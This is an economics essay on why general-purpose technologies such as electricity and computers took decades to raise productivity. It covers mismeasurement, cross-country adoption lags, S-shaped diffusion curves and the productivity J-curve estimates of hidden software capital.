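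To test whether American companies simply owned better workplaces, Bloom and his co-authors also examined takeovers. Workplaces that American firms bought had got no more from their computers before the takeover than workplaces that other multinationals bought, but they got more afterwards. In a separate survey of management in European firms, stricter practices for hiring, promoting, rewarding and dismissing staff accounted for most of the American advantage.

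The comparison between workplaces bought by American multinationals and those bought by other multinationals is the best evidence that the payoff from computers depended on how firms were managed. The American buyers may have chosen workplaces that were already about to improve, but other multinationals had the same reasons to look for them. Two firms using identical machines could therefore wait different lengths of time for the payoff, which makes it hard to speak of a single lag for computers.

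David gave another reason why so few firms reorganised early. In the 1970s manufacturers sold machines designed for particular jobs, such as word processors for producing contracts and insurance forms. Personal computers displaced these in the mid-1980s because they were more flexible and easier to upgrade. But general-purpose machines and software were not designed for any particular office's work, and adapting them was expensive. David noted that owning a personal computer could cost a business ten times its purchase price. Even writing a letter involved style sheets, file servers, backups and someone to fix the equipment.

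Many companies also used their personal computers largely as terminals for an old mainframe, much as early electric factories had kept their line shafts.

### Output that the statistics missed

Some economists suspected that the slowdown was partly an illusion, created by price indexes that overstated inflation and so understated the growth of output.

However, measurement error can explain a slowdown only if the error grew. If statisticians understated growth by one percentage point both before and after 1973, measured productivity growth would be too low in both periods, but the fall between them would be correct.

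In 1996 an official commission under the economist Michael Boskin concluded that the American consumer price index overstated inflation by 1.1 percentage points a year. David used this figure to make a generous estimate of how much mismeasurement could have contributed to the productivity slowdown. He supposed that the error began in 1966 and reduced measured output growth by 0.6 to 1.1 points a year. Correcting for this would raise TFP growth in 1966–89 from 0.04% to between 0.64% and 1.14%, still 0.3 to 0.8 points below the earlier rate. The commission had found no evidence that the error began in the 1960s.

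A shift in the economy towards work that is hard to measure may also have contributed to the slowdown. The economist Zvi Griliches put construction, trade, finance and other services in this category. Their share of private output rose from about 50% in 1947–69 to 60% in 1969–90. Output per hour grew more slowly in these industries, but the shift explained only 0.13 percentage points of the slowdown, less than 12% of it. Abramovitz and David got 12% by assuming a large and constant error in these industries' prices.

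David thought new products were a more promising explanation. Statisticians usually add a product to the index only after it has become popular, so they miss the steep fall in its price just after launch. This error grows when products turn over faster. By one rough estimate, recently introduced goods rose from 9% to 46% of the products in a typical American supermarket between 1975 and 1992. But David also suspected that each additional brand of cereal or style of running shoe was worth less to buyers than the one before. Nobody has produced an estimate of the error from new products that is large enough to account for the slowdown.

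Mismeasurement is no better at explaining the fall in productivity growth after 2004. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that it could explain the fall only if the statistics began to understate growth by more at about that time. Adjusting for their estimates of hidden software capital makes the slowdown larger.

David argued that a major new technology is likely to start as a small share of the capital stock, require slow reorganisation and cause mismeasurement, so economists should not treat these as rival explanations. This seems right about why computers had so little visible effect before 1995, but none of the three explains more than a modest part of the earlier fall in productivity growth.

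### Why a computer is not a dynamo

*The Dynamo & the Computer* (David, 1990) lists differences between computers and electric power, most of which suggest that computers would be harder to use well.

People have to work with a computer far more closely than with a motor. A machinist needs to know when to switch the motor on, while a clerk must understand how a program represents an order or a customer. David thought designing this connection between people and machines was much subtler than wiring a building for light and power.

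Information also differs from electric current because doubling the current can double the work done, while a second copy of a sales report is of no use to a manager who has already read it. Since copying costs almost nothing, the market price of information is a poor guide to its value. Low copying costs also encourage people to send too much information, and sorting through the excess can take their colleagues' time away from work that would have appeared in the statistics.

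The most important difference is that old factories eventually wore out, which gave their owners an occasion to redesign them, whereas a company's files, codes and procedures do not wear out. An insurer can keep using the same policy records and approval steps for decades, moving them from one computer to the next, without ever having to redesign them. In 2000 David observed that the stock of old mainframe software had kept growing for much of the period since the 1960s, without anyone rewriting it to make good use of faster hardware.

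Many old programs stored years as two digits, and firms had to repair or replace them before 2000. This was the closest firms came to a forced redesign. Such deadlines are rare, so firms usually need some other reason to reorganise office work, such as a competitor that already works in the new way. The life of the equipment is therefore a poor guide to how quickly firms redesign their information systems.

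David defended the parallel between computers and factory electrification against critics who thought computers had spread too fast for it to be useful. He calculated that computers' share of the services provided by all business equipment grew by 26.4% a year from 1979 to 1997, using his own extension of the data after 1992. From 1899 to 1914, the motors that drove machinery on factory floors gained on other factory power at nearly the same rate, 26.2% a year.

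The match is less impressive than it looks. Oliner and Sichel warned in 1994 that when computer prices are falling so fast, shares calculated at constant prices depend heavily on the base year. In 1993, computers were 17.8% of business investment in equipment and buildings at 1987 prices, but 7.6% at the prices firms actually paid. David's measure probably has the same problem. He himself thought such close numerical matches were more likely than not to be coincidences.

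### A short boom

Much of the productivity revival that began in 1995 had little to do with firms learning to use computers, though it looked like the delayed payoff that David had said was possible. It began about 25 years after the first microprocessor and more than forty years after the first commercial computers of the early 1950s. The surge of the 1920s came forty years after Edison's first power stations.

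Oliner and Sichel divided the acceleration of 1.05 points between 1991–95 and 1996–99 as follows.

| Source | Points a year |
|---|---|
| More information technology per hour worked | 0.46 |
| Higher TFP in making computers and the chips inside them | 0.26 |
| Higher TFP in making other chips | 0.11 |
| More of other kinds of capital per hour | 0.04 |
| Change in the skills of the workforce | −0.13 |
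| Higher TFP in the rest of business | 0.32 |

Chip and computer makers therefore accounted for 0.37 points, more than a third of the total. Oliner and Sichel inferred these manufacturers' productivity from prices. If wages and material prices stay the same while a manufacturer sells each chip for much less, it must be using fewer inputs per chip, or it would go out of business. A price war could also lower prices for a while, but that should reduce profits, and Intel's profit margin rose from 20% of sales in 1990–95 to 25% in 1996–99.

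Productivity gains in making computers do not depend on other firms reorganising, so they cannot be a delayed payoff from using computers. The 0.46 points came mainly from firms buying more equipment. The payoff from reorganisation would mostly appear in the last row, as higher TFP in the rest of business, although firms that had learnt to use computers well may also have bought more of them. The 0.32 points in that row could also partly reflect firms working their staff and machines harder in a strong economy. Oliner and Sichel did not try to separate this effect from the payoff from reorganisation.

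In 1999 Robert Gordon argued that computer manufacturing explained all of the acceleration in productivity growth that remained after removing the effects of the business cycle. Revised national accounts weakened his case by raising his estimate of this underlying acceleration from 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points. Computer makers still accounted for about 0.3 points, so computer users could have contributed some of the rest.

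The internet probably explains little of the productivity revival. Oliner and Sichel took a generous estimate of $135 billion in online sales in 1999, assumed that selling online saved 10% of costs, and calculated a saving of $15 billion. That was 0.2% of business output, spread over several years.

The productivity boom ended in the mid-2000s. Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, considers its early end a disappointment that deserves as much attention as the familiar story of electrification. The slowdown extended beyond the United States. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that annual growth in output per hour fell after 2004 in 27 of 32 mostly rich countries, by an average of 0.9 percentage points.

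Comparisons between industries give further reason to doubt the productivity benefits of computers. *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, an earlier article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, looked for these benefits by comparing industries that used computers heavily with those that did not. *Return of the Solow Paradox?* (2014), by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues, made the same kind of comparison within American manufacturing. Outside the industries that made computers, it found only limited signs of faster productivity growth among heavy users, and none after the late 1990s.

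Output in the computer-intensive industries also fell relative to the rest of manufacturing. Where output per hour rose faster, it was because employment fell even more than output. This casts some doubt on the idea that computers were transforming these industries, since a manufacturer that becomes much more efficient can usually cut its prices and sell more.

Acemoglu and his co-authors studied only manufacturing, though, and banks and wholesalers were among the heaviest users of computers. Their results can therefore be consistent with those of Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, who looked across the economy and found the American productivity acceleration concentrated in industries that used information technology intensively. Computers may have helped wholesalers, who used them to track stock, much more than they helped furniture factories.

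A productivity boom can leave a lasting gain even after it ends. When firms replace a slow way of handling orders with a fast one, productivity grows while the new method spreads and stops growing once everyone has it, but the economy keeps the higher level of output. Nine years of growth at 3% instead of 1.5% would leave output per hour about 14% higher than it would have been. That is a large gain, but computers account for only part of it, and it did not restore the growth rates of the 1950s and 1960s.

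## How long adoption takes and what sets the time

Two cases, electric power and computers in the United States, are too few to establish how long adoption usually takes. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covered 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) found an average of 42 years for 25 technologies in 139 countries, and *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) found 41 years for 31 technologies. The three studies share a method and much of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies would be.

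The average also conceals enormous differences between technologies. These are some of the estimates by Fink and colleagues.

| Technology | Invention date used | Average lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
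| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

In a 2008 draft of their paper, Comin and Hobijn estimated that the average adoption lag was 47 years, with a standard deviation of 39. Differences between technologies accounted for 54% of the variation in lags, and differences between countries for only 18%.

Newer technologies have spread faster. The adoption lag fell by 4.3 years on average for each decade later that a technology was invented. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so digital technology did not start it. Comin and Hobijn say the trend can't go on forever. If it continued from the personal computer's 14-year lag, the lag would reach zero for anything invented after about 2006. Fink and colleagues instead estimate that the lag falls by about 1.1% for each year later that a technology is invented, which halves it roughly every 62 years.

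The very short recent lags are somewhat suspect. Norway launched 4G in 2009 and the data stop in 2023, so no measured 4G lag could exceed 14 years. The lags also start at different stages of development. Solar power's is counted from a laboratory cell made in 1954, while 4G's is counted from the commercial launch of the fourth generation of a product people already used. The decline among older technologies is more trustworthy, because ships, railways and cars have had a century or more in which long lags could appear.

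### Reading a lag from a curve

Few countries recorded when they first used a telephone or a lorry, but many later counted how many they had. Comin and Hobijn infer the adoption date from how fast that number was growing. In their model, use of a technology grows quickly just after it arrives and then more slowly. If its use is still climbing steeply, after allowing for the country's income, the country must have started recently. With the values they assume, the equation is:

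log of use = country constant + log of GDP + trend + b × (0.3 × log of years since adoption − 0.7 × log of GDP per person)

Only the "years since adoption" term bends the curve. Five years after adoption, it adds 6% a year (0.3 ÷ 5) to the growth of use, and after fifty years it adds 0.6%. Both figures scale with b. Comin and Hobijn estimated b and the trend from American data and assumed both were the same everywhere. They then looked for the adoption date that best fitted each country's record.

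For steam and motor ships, this gives adoption dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. The estimates are closer to the delay of the whole curve than to the wait for first use. Japan, for example, already had steamships in the 1850s. The estimates also depend on how well the curve fits the data, and the fit is poor for Japan because the country lost almost its entire merchant fleet in the Second World War.

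This method of estimating adoption lags often fails. Comin and Hobijn had enough data for 1,278 country-technology pairs but kept only 836 of the estimates. Most of the others implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before it was invented. Fink and colleagues could use only 57% of their estimates. Old records are scarcest in poor countries, where adoption was slowest, so the averages probably understate lags there.

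Adoption lags also don't measure how much a country uses a technology after adopting it. Two countries can get the telephone in the same year and still have very different numbers of telephones relative to their income. Comin and Mestieri call this the intensity of use, and estimate that it is about half as high in non-Western countries as in Western ones. In the version of their paper published in 2018, they conclude that lags in poor and rich countries have converged over two centuries while intensity has diverged. In their model, these two trends account for about three quarters of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries since 1820, with lags mattering more in the nineteenth century and intensity in the twentieth.

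Fink and colleagues find signs that the gap in intensity has begun to close, and they estimate that developing economies are 35% ahead of advanced ones in 4G. But their data for mobile networks measure how many people live within range of a signal. A village with good coverage and few phones looks the same as one where everybody is online, so the mobile figures are weak evidence about use.

Comin and Hobijn found in earlier work that the most important influences on how soon a country adopts a technology were education and skills, the type of government, openness to trade, and whether the country had adopted the technology's predecessors. These influences can change. Japan adopted steamships about as late as Latin America did, but it adopted a steelmaking process from the 1950s five years sooner than other rich countries.

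### The S-shaped curve

Researchers who can count adopters directly usually find that their share follows an S-shaped curve. A few people adopt early, then adoption accelerates, and it slows again as few non-adopters remain. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches fitted the standard version, the logistic curve, to American farmers' switch to hybrid corn:

share at time t = K ÷ (1 + e^−(a + bt))

K is the ceiling that the share approaches, a places the curve in time, and b is the growth parameter, which has nothing to do with the b in Comin and Hobijn's equation. With a ceiling of 100%, the ratio of adopters to non-adopters equals e^(a + bt), so it multiplies by e^b every year. At 10% adoption the ratio is 1 to 9, and at 90% it is 9 to 1, which is 81 times as high. The time between them is therefore:

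years from 10% to 90% = ln 81 ÷ b ≈ 4.4 ÷ b

A growth parameter of 0.1 gives 44 years, 0.2 gives 22 years and 0.4 gives 11.

In Devine's figures for factory electrification, electricity's share of factory horsepower was 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. The ratio of electric to other power therefore rose from 0.33 to 1.13 and then to 3.5, which implies a b of about 0.12 in both decades, or about 37 years to go from 10% to 90%. The curve fits less well before 1909. It implies a share of about 9% in 1899, but the actual share was below 5%, so electricity grew faster than the curve between 1899 and 1909.

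*Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (Manuelli and Seshadri, 2014) lists the same measure for other technologies: 54 years for steam locomotives, 25 for diesel locomotives and between 4 and 12 for hybrid corn. In Arnulf Grübler's survey of 265 innovations, most took between 15 and 30 years. These figures exclude the time before adoption reaches 10%, which was about twenty years for electric power in factories.

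A logistic curve is much easier to fit after the event, because early growth contains little information about how many firms will eventually adopt a technology. Suppose a survey finds that 1% of firms use some machine, and a year later 2% do. If every firm will eventually buy one, the curve predicts 4.0% in the third year. If only a tenth of firms ever will, it predicts 3.6%. No ordinary survey could reliably detect that difference, even though the final number of adopters differs tenfold. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, reports that the curve also stops fitting once the data include how heavily each adopter uses a technology, which is why the cross-country studies use a different equation.

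We also can't tell from the S shape what caused it. People may learn about a technology from earlier users, so that it spreads rather like an infection. Or they may all know about it but adopt at different times, because it becomes worthwhile for large or well-staffed firms before small ones. A gradual fall in price can then produce the same curve without anyone learning from earlier users.

### Sensible waiting

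Buyers can benefit from delaying the purchase of a machine that already works, so adoption may be slow even when nothing obstructs it. Economists have often attributed slow adoption to obstacles such as ignorance, scarce credit or resistance from people the technology threatens.

Suppose a tractor costs $1,000 now, will cost $800 next year, and would save a farmer $150 a year. Over fifteen years it would save $2,250, so buying it is profitable. But a farmer who waits a year gives up $150 in savings, pays $200 less for the tractor, and earns a year's interest on the $1,000. The farmer does better to wait until the yearly saving exceeds the interest plus the expected fall in price. An improvement in quality has the same effect as a price cut, since $1,000 will buy a better tractor next year.

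American farms took about fifty years to replace horses with tractors. They had over 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and still had about 3 million in 1960. Historians have found this puzzlingly slow. Sally Clarke estimated that in the corn belt in 1929, for every farmer who owned a tractor there was another who should have bought one.

Falling tractor prices alone can't explain the delay. The quality-adjusted price of a tractor dropped steeply until the mid-1920s and then changed little, yet adoption sped up only after 1940. Manuelli and Seshadri point to wages. Farming with horses took more labour, so keeping them made sense while labour was cheap. Real farm wages stagnated until about 1930, fell by half by 1934, and doubled between 1940 and 1950.

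To test this, Manuelli and Seshadri built a model in which farmers can rent anything they need and choose the cheapest combination of tractors, horses, land and labour each year. The model leaves out ignorance, credit limits and the costs of learning. Given the actual prices, wages and interest rates, it closely reproduced the number of tractors from 1910 to 1960, including the S-shaped growth, and reproduced the number of horses reasonably well. They conclude that improvements in tractors and, more importantly, rising wages set the pace of adoption.

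The result is a good reason not to treat slow adoption as proof of an obstacle, but it is less persuasive as evidence that there were no obstacles. The model assumes perfect rental markets. Many farmers did hire tractor services, but a small farmer who couldn't get a tractor in the week he needed to plough would have faced the problem Clarke described. Manuelli and Seshadri also take the improvement of tractors as given, so the model does not explain why good ones took so long to arrive.

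Gross explains in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* that early tractors suited only a few crops and tasks. They spread quickly for those uses, but hardly at all for others until manufacturers developed more versatile models. A farmer who still used horses to weed between rows of corn in 1925 may have had no tractor that could do the job. A single national adoption curve hides these differences because it combines all uses.

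### Steam engines and telephone exchanges

Steam power had an even longer delay than electricity, much of it spent waiting for better engines. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Nicholas Crafts, 2004) uses growth accounting to estimate steam's effect on British productivity. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but steam added almost nothing to the growth of output per worker before 1830. Its contribution peaked at about 0.4 percentage points a year between 1850 and 1870. Early engines burned so much coal that many mill owners did better with water wheels, and steam became much cheaper only when high-pressure engines spread around the middle of the century.

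Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) date the electricity and information technology eras from roughly when each technology reached 1% of use in the median industry, which was 1894 for electricity and 1971 for information technology. They find that American households took up personal computers about as quickly as they had taken up electricity. This is a useful check on the cross-country figures, in which the average lag fell from 49 years for electricity to 14 for personal computers. Part of that fall reflects poorer countries catching up. Fink and colleagues find that for each year later a technology was invented, its adoption lag was 1.2% shorter in developing economies but only 0.7% shorter in advanced ones.

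Inventors developed automatic telephone switching, which connects calls without an operator, in the 1880s. AT&T began to install it only in the late 1910s and finished in the late 1970s, although it had none of the usual reasons for slow adoption. It was the largest firm in the United States for much of the twentieth century, with ample capital and its own engineers and equipment factories. In *Organizational Frictions and Increasing Returns to Automation*, James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross (2021) asked why the firm took nearly a century.

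Operators once made up more than half of AT&T's workforce, and the company had built its equipment, billing and customer service around them. It had to adapt both the switches and the rest of the business before it could automate. Even then, automatic exchanges paid only in large markets, where manual switching had become costly and complicated. They reached smaller towns as the equipment improved and the number of telephones grew.

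AT&T therefore delayed partly because waiting was sensible and partly because reorganising was slow. The case counts against the idea that a capable, well-informed firm will automate quickly once a machine can do the central task. But AT&T was close to a monopoly, and competition might have forced it to move faster.

### Few cases, chosen after they succeeded

Steam, electricity and computers are almost the only technologies that most economists accept as general-purpose and that have a long enough record to study. The cross-country averages add few others. They mostly cover narrower inventions such as heart surgery, synthetic fibres and steel furnaces, so their 45-year average is not an estimate for general-purpose technologies.

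Three cases leave a lot of uncertainty about the next one. Even if the lags of all general-purpose technologies were independent draws from the same distribution, the fourth would have a one-in-four chance of being the shortest of the four and a one-in-four chance of being the longest, so there would be a 50% chance that it fell outside the range of the first three. If technology in general is speeding up, the past range is an even worse guide.

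The technologies in these studies also all succeeded. *The Intensive Margin of Technology Adoption* describes the database behind the cross-country work as covering 104 technologies, of which Comin and Hobijn used 15. Fink and colleagues deliberately chose major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted. This is reasonable for measuring how successful technologies spread, but we do not yet know whether a new invention will be one of them. The average lag does not measure an invention's chance of success, and it excludes every invention that people are still waiting to see adopted.

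The choice of start date can also change the measured lag by decades. American manufacturing productivity began to surge in about 1919. That was 53 years after Siemens's dynamo, 37 years after the opening of the New York power station, which Comin and Hobijn use as the invention date for electricity, and 25 years after Jovanovic and Rousseau's date. For steam, moving the start from Watt's patent to Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 adds 57 years. Forecasters can therefore usually find a reasonable start date to support either a long lag or a short one.

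Forecasters can safely conclude from the record that a technology can work, make money for some users and still take decades to reach most of the others. The record doesn't establish how long a new technology will take, and a narrow range based on three precedents is overconfident.

The causes of past delays are more useful than their average length, because a forecaster can look for them in a new case. Tractor adoption depended on the wages of the workers whom tractors replaced, so cheap labour should slow the adoption of a labour-saving technology even when it works well. Expected improvements delay purchases mainly when buyers must commit to something durable. A firm that rents software by the month has little reason to wait for next year's version, because it can switch later, but a firm that would have to retrain its staff around this year's version might wait. AT&T's experience suggests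 finding out how much of the business depends on the people who now do the task. Surveys of how many firms have bought the technology do not measure this.

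## The productivity J-curve: the model and its estimates

In 1994 Elhanan Helpman and Manuel Trajtenberg built a model, published in 1998 as *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, in which a new general-purpose technology can lower an economy's output before raising it. The technology has little effect until firms have developed enough complementary inputs, such as machines and components that work with it. Output and productivity grow slowly or even decline while firms develop those inputs. Once enough of them exist, growth picks up, and it lasts until another general-purpose technology arrives and the cycle repeats.

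Output can fall because people who are developing new inputs are not making goods. Suppose 100 workers each make one unit of goods a year, and 10 of them leave to design components for the new technology. The other 90 keep using the old technology until the components are ready, so output drops to 90 units a year. People consume less for several years in return for consuming more later.

Helpman and Trajtenberg could not work out algebraically how the cycle depends on each assumption, so they simulated it over a wide range of values. They suggested cautiously that the history of electrification, and perhaps of computers, might support the pattern. In their follow-up, *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, industries adopt the technology one after another. Each adoption sets off its own two-phase cycle, and the series ends in a spell of sustained growth. National figures for such an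 economy might show several shallow dips instead of a single deep one.

### A dip that is partly an accounting error

The productivity J-curve begins with the same diversion of effort. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson presented the basic idea at a conference in 2017, explained it in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (2019), and then developed it into a formal model. Unlike the earlier account, theirs counts what the ten diverted workers produce. If those workers spend the year designing processes worth ten units of goods, the economy has still produced 100 units' worth. Official statistics record only 90 units from the same 100 workers, so measured productivity falls by a tenth although nobody has become less efficient.

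Later, statisticians overstate TFP growth instead. Suppose all 100 workers return to making goods, and the new processes help them make 110 units. Statisticians see the same workers and machines producing more and attribute the whole increase to TFP, but some of it is the return on an asset that the firm paid for years before.

Both models therefore imply that people have fewer goods for a while. They differ over how much of the dip in productivity is real.

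The term "J-curve" has a narrower meaning in the model than in commentary, where it often describes any technology with late benefits. In the model, a technology could produce the whole pattern without ever raising true TFP, as long as firms built a lot of unrecorded assets and earned an ordinary return on them. The name comes from international trade, where a fall in a country's currency can worsen its trade balance before improving it. Larry Summers, the former US Treasury secretary, pointed out the resemblance.

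### Deriving the error

The size of the error depends on a handful of quantities, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues write as follows.

- Y is measured output, in dollars.
- I is the amount of new capital, such as computers, that firms buy in a year. Its market price is z, so firms spend zI on it, and zI/Y is that spending as a share of output.
- λ (lambda) is what a unit of this capital is worth to the firm once it is installed and working, including the training and redesigned processes that go with it.
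- g_I is the yearly growth rate of investment, and g_K is the yearly growth rate of the capital stock.

The ratio λ/z is the value a firm ends up with for each dollar it spends on recorded capital. If a $1,000 computer comes with $2,000 of training and new procedures, λ/z is 3. Subtracting 1 gives the hidden investment per recorded dollar, here $2. Multiplying that by recorded investment, zI, gives total hidden investment, H = (λ/z − 1) × zI.

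National accounts leave H out of output. If λ/z is constant, H grows at the same rate as recorded investment, so including H would add (H/Y) × g_I to output growth.

National accounts also leave hidden capital out of inputs. All output is somebody's income, so adding H to output means adding H to income as well. The accounts already include wages, which means that the extra income belongs to the owners of capital. Capital's share of income is therefore higher by H/Y, and growth accounting should subtract a further (H/Y) × g_K. Putting the two corrections together gives:

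true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = (λ/z − 1) × (zI/Y) × (g_I − g_K)

Official figures understate TFP growth when the right-hand side is positive and overstate it when the right-hand side is negative. The sign depends only on whether investment is growing faster than the capital stock.

In a hypothetical early phase, each dollar of recorded investment comes with two dollars of unrecorded investment, so λ/z is 3. Firms spend 2% of output on the new capital, investment grows by 30% a year, and the capital stock grows by 10%.

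(3 − 1) × 0.02 × (30 − 10) = 0.8

Official figures then understate TFP growth by 0.8 percentage points a year. If true growth were 1.5%, statisticians would report 0.7%.

Years later, firms spend 4% of output on the new capital, but investment grows by only 5% a year while the stock still grows by 10%.

(3 − 1) × 0.04 × (5 − 10) = −0.4

Official figures now overstate growth by 0.4 percentage points a year. Hidden investment has grown from 4% to 8% of measured output, but it is no longer rising fast enough to outweigh the contribution of the hidden capital already in use.

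Measured productivity growth can also be too high while the measured level is still too low. Five years of the early phase would leave measured TFP about 4% below its true level. In the late phase the gap closes by 0.4 points a year, so official figures would overstate growth for ten years before the level was right again.

In the first years of a new technology, the error is usually small, however fast investment is growing, because firms are spending so little on it. With an investment share of 0.1%, investment growing by 100% a year, capital growing by 50% and the same λ/z of 3, the error is only 0.1 points. The understatement is largest when firms already spend a substantial amount on the technology and are still increasing that spending rapidly.

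The formula is slightly approximate because it divides H by measured output. In a 2022 talk on the work of Brynjolfsson and colleagues, Syverson gave a version that uses total output, including the hidden part:

true TFP growth = (1 − η) × measured TFP growth + η × (g_I − g_K)

Here η (eta) is hidden investment's share of total output. In the early example, η is 0.04 ÷ 1.04, or 3.8%. If measured TFP growth is 1%, true growth is 1.73%, compared with 1.8% from the simpler formula.

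Both versions assume that hidden capital grows at the same rate as recorded capital. This is doubtful early on, when firms have almost no hidden capital and are adding to it quickly. Faster growth in hidden capital would mean a larger input to subtract, so the formula probably overstates the early error.

### Using share prices to find hidden capital

Nobody records λ, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer it from the stock market. If investors expect training and new procedures to raise a company's profits, they should pay more for its shares, even though its accounts may leave these investments out.

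Suppose two retailers each own shops and stock that cost $500 million, and one of them has also bought $10 million of software. If investors value the first company at $500 million and the second at $600 million, the software appears to be worth $100 million. That makes λ/z equal to 10 and implies $90 million of hidden capital in addition to the $10 million of software on the books.

Real companies differ in many ways, so researchers use regression to estimate how much market value is associated with an extra dollar of each kind of asset. A coefficient of 1 means that investors value the asset at its recorded cost. A higher coefficient suggests that the asset comes with something the accounts have missed. This may include the output a firm loses when installing equipment quickly disrupts its work. A machine that already works is worth more than one still in its box, and the model treats the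 difference as part of hidden investment.

The 2018 version of the paper applied this method to research and development at American listed companies, using more than 665,000 observations from 1961 to 2017. Each dollar of ordinary assets was associated with $1.00 to $1.02 of market value, while each dollar of accumulated research spending was associated with $1.85 to $2.98, depending on what else the regression controlled for.

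Although this hidden capital is large, correcting for it hardly changes TFP. American companies have increased their research spending fairly steadily for decades, so g_I and g_K are close together and the two errors nearly cancel. A technology therefore produces a noticeable J-curve only if hidden investment is both large and growing unusually fast.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues lacked comparable firm-level data for software and computer hardware, so they could not estimate λ/z in the same way. They relied on a 2002 study by Brynjolfsson, Lorin Hitt and Shinkyu Yang, in which a dollar of computer capital was associated with about $12 of market value. The standard error was about $4, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly $4 to $20. They used 10 in their main calculation and also tried smaller values.

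### How large the adjustment is

In their January 2020 revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that the true level of US TFP was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. They kept the 15.9% figure in the final article, published in 2021, and attributed it to hidden capital associated with computer hardware and software.

Most of the 15.9% adjustment comes from software. In a 2022 talk, Syverson put the 2016 figures at 12.4% for software and 3.7% for hardware. He thought hardware had already entered its late phase, with official figures slightly overstating growth, but he was less sure that software had. The errors built up over about fifty years, so the total adjustment averages roughly 0.3 percentage points a year.

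The 15.9% estimate is much less certain than its decimal place suggests, because it depends heavily on an assumed value of λ/z that was borrowed from elsewhere. If λ/z is 10, each recorded dollar comes with $9 of hidden investment. If it is 3, the hidden investment falls to $2 and the adjustment would shrink to around 4%. Even 4% would be a lot of missing capital in an economy the size of the United States.

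In the 2018 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also considered whether AI was already causing an error of this kind. American GDP grew by 2.72% a year in 2000–07 and by 2.17% a year in 2010–17, a difference of 0.55 percentage points, which was worth $107 billion in 2017. One estimate put companies' investment in AI in 2016 at $26 billion to $39 billion. To account for the $107 billion, there would have had to be $2.70 to $4.10 of hidden investment for each recorded dollar. They called this "not implausible", given how highly investors had valued computers.

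That calculation covers only one year of lost growth, because hidden investment that jumps from nothing to $107 billion and then stays there lowers measured growth only once. To lower growth by 0.55 points every year from 2010 to 2017, it would have had to rise by another 0.55% of GDP each year, reaching roughly $750 billion by 2017, about 20 to 30 times what companies were then spending on AI. The 2018 paper described AI as an unlikely explanation for most of the earlier shortfall, and the 2020 revision called its effects "small but growing". Syverson said in 2022 that AI investment before 2020 had probably been too small to affect national figures. The estimate is best read as an early illustration of the method, made years before ChatGPT.

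### What else share prices contain

Monopoly profits, like training and better processes, can raise a company's market value above the cost of its assets. A monopolist can charge high prices for decades, and investors will pay for those profits. If companies with market power also tend to own a lot of software, a regression will attribute some of their monopoly profits to hidden software capital. The J-curve model assumes competitive firms that cannot set their own prices, so it does not account for such profits separately.

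Market power seems unlikely to explain most of the result for research. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared companies within the same industry and year, which removes any advantage the whole industry shares, a dollar of research capital was still associated with $2.98 of market value. Comparing each company with itself in other years, which removes any advantage it keeps permanently, lowered the figure only to $2.36.

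This is less reassuring about software, which accounts for most of the final adjustment, because software can create market power as well as accompany it. A booking site that every hotel has to use may be worth far more than it cost, partly because it is well engineered and partly because hotels have no alternative. Only the value from good engineering reflects the kind of productive asset the model is meant to measure.

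Investors' moods also affect the estimates. When the regression for research spending is run separately for each year, the estimated value rises and falls with the stock market, though the useful knowledge in American laboratories cannot have changed that quickly. The software calculation holds λ/z constant, which keeps a single year's bubble from distorting the result. But the constant comes from the late 1980s and the 1990s, when share prices were mostly rising, and investors may have been too optimistic about computers for much of that time.

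I would expect these problems to make the adjustment too large more often than too small.

Monopoly profits and excessive optimism both raise λ/z. Errors in companies' records of their computers could lower it, but not necessarily by the same amount.

### When hidden investment fails

If a firm spends a year retraining its staff around a new system and then abandons the system, it has given up output and built nothing, so the fall in its measured productivity was real. Counting the cost of such projects as investment would make the economy look more productive than it was.

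The stock-market method handles ordinary failures fairly well. Suppose ten firms each spend $1 million on redesign, nine of them waste the money, and the tenth gets a process worth $10 million. Investors who understand the odds will value the ten projects at $10 million in total, which is what they cost. The method works only if investors are right on average, though they can be wrong about any particular firm.

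It works less well if the technology itself disappoints, because then the projects all fail together. Investors might value the ten projects at $10 million for several years before discovering that none of them works. During those years the adjusted figures would show a stock of valuable hidden capital, and the mistake would show up in share prices only when they fell. This matters most for a new general-purpose technology, since many firms are making similar bets with little experience to guide them.

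### The slowdown after 2004

Adjusting for hidden capital makes the productivity slowdown larger, at least in the data up to 2018 that Syverson described in his 2022 talk.

The published levels help to show why the adjustment doesn't make the slowdown after 2004 smaller. Between the end of 2004 and the end of 2017, the gap between adjusted and official TFP widened from 11.3% to 15.9%, which added about 0.3 points a year to growth. For the slowdown to shrink, the adjustment would have to have added less than that in the previous ten years, so the gap would already have been about 8% by the end of 1994. But in the 2018 paper the gap became noticeable only during the 1990s, so the adjustment must have added more to annual growth in the ten years before 2004 than it did afterwards.

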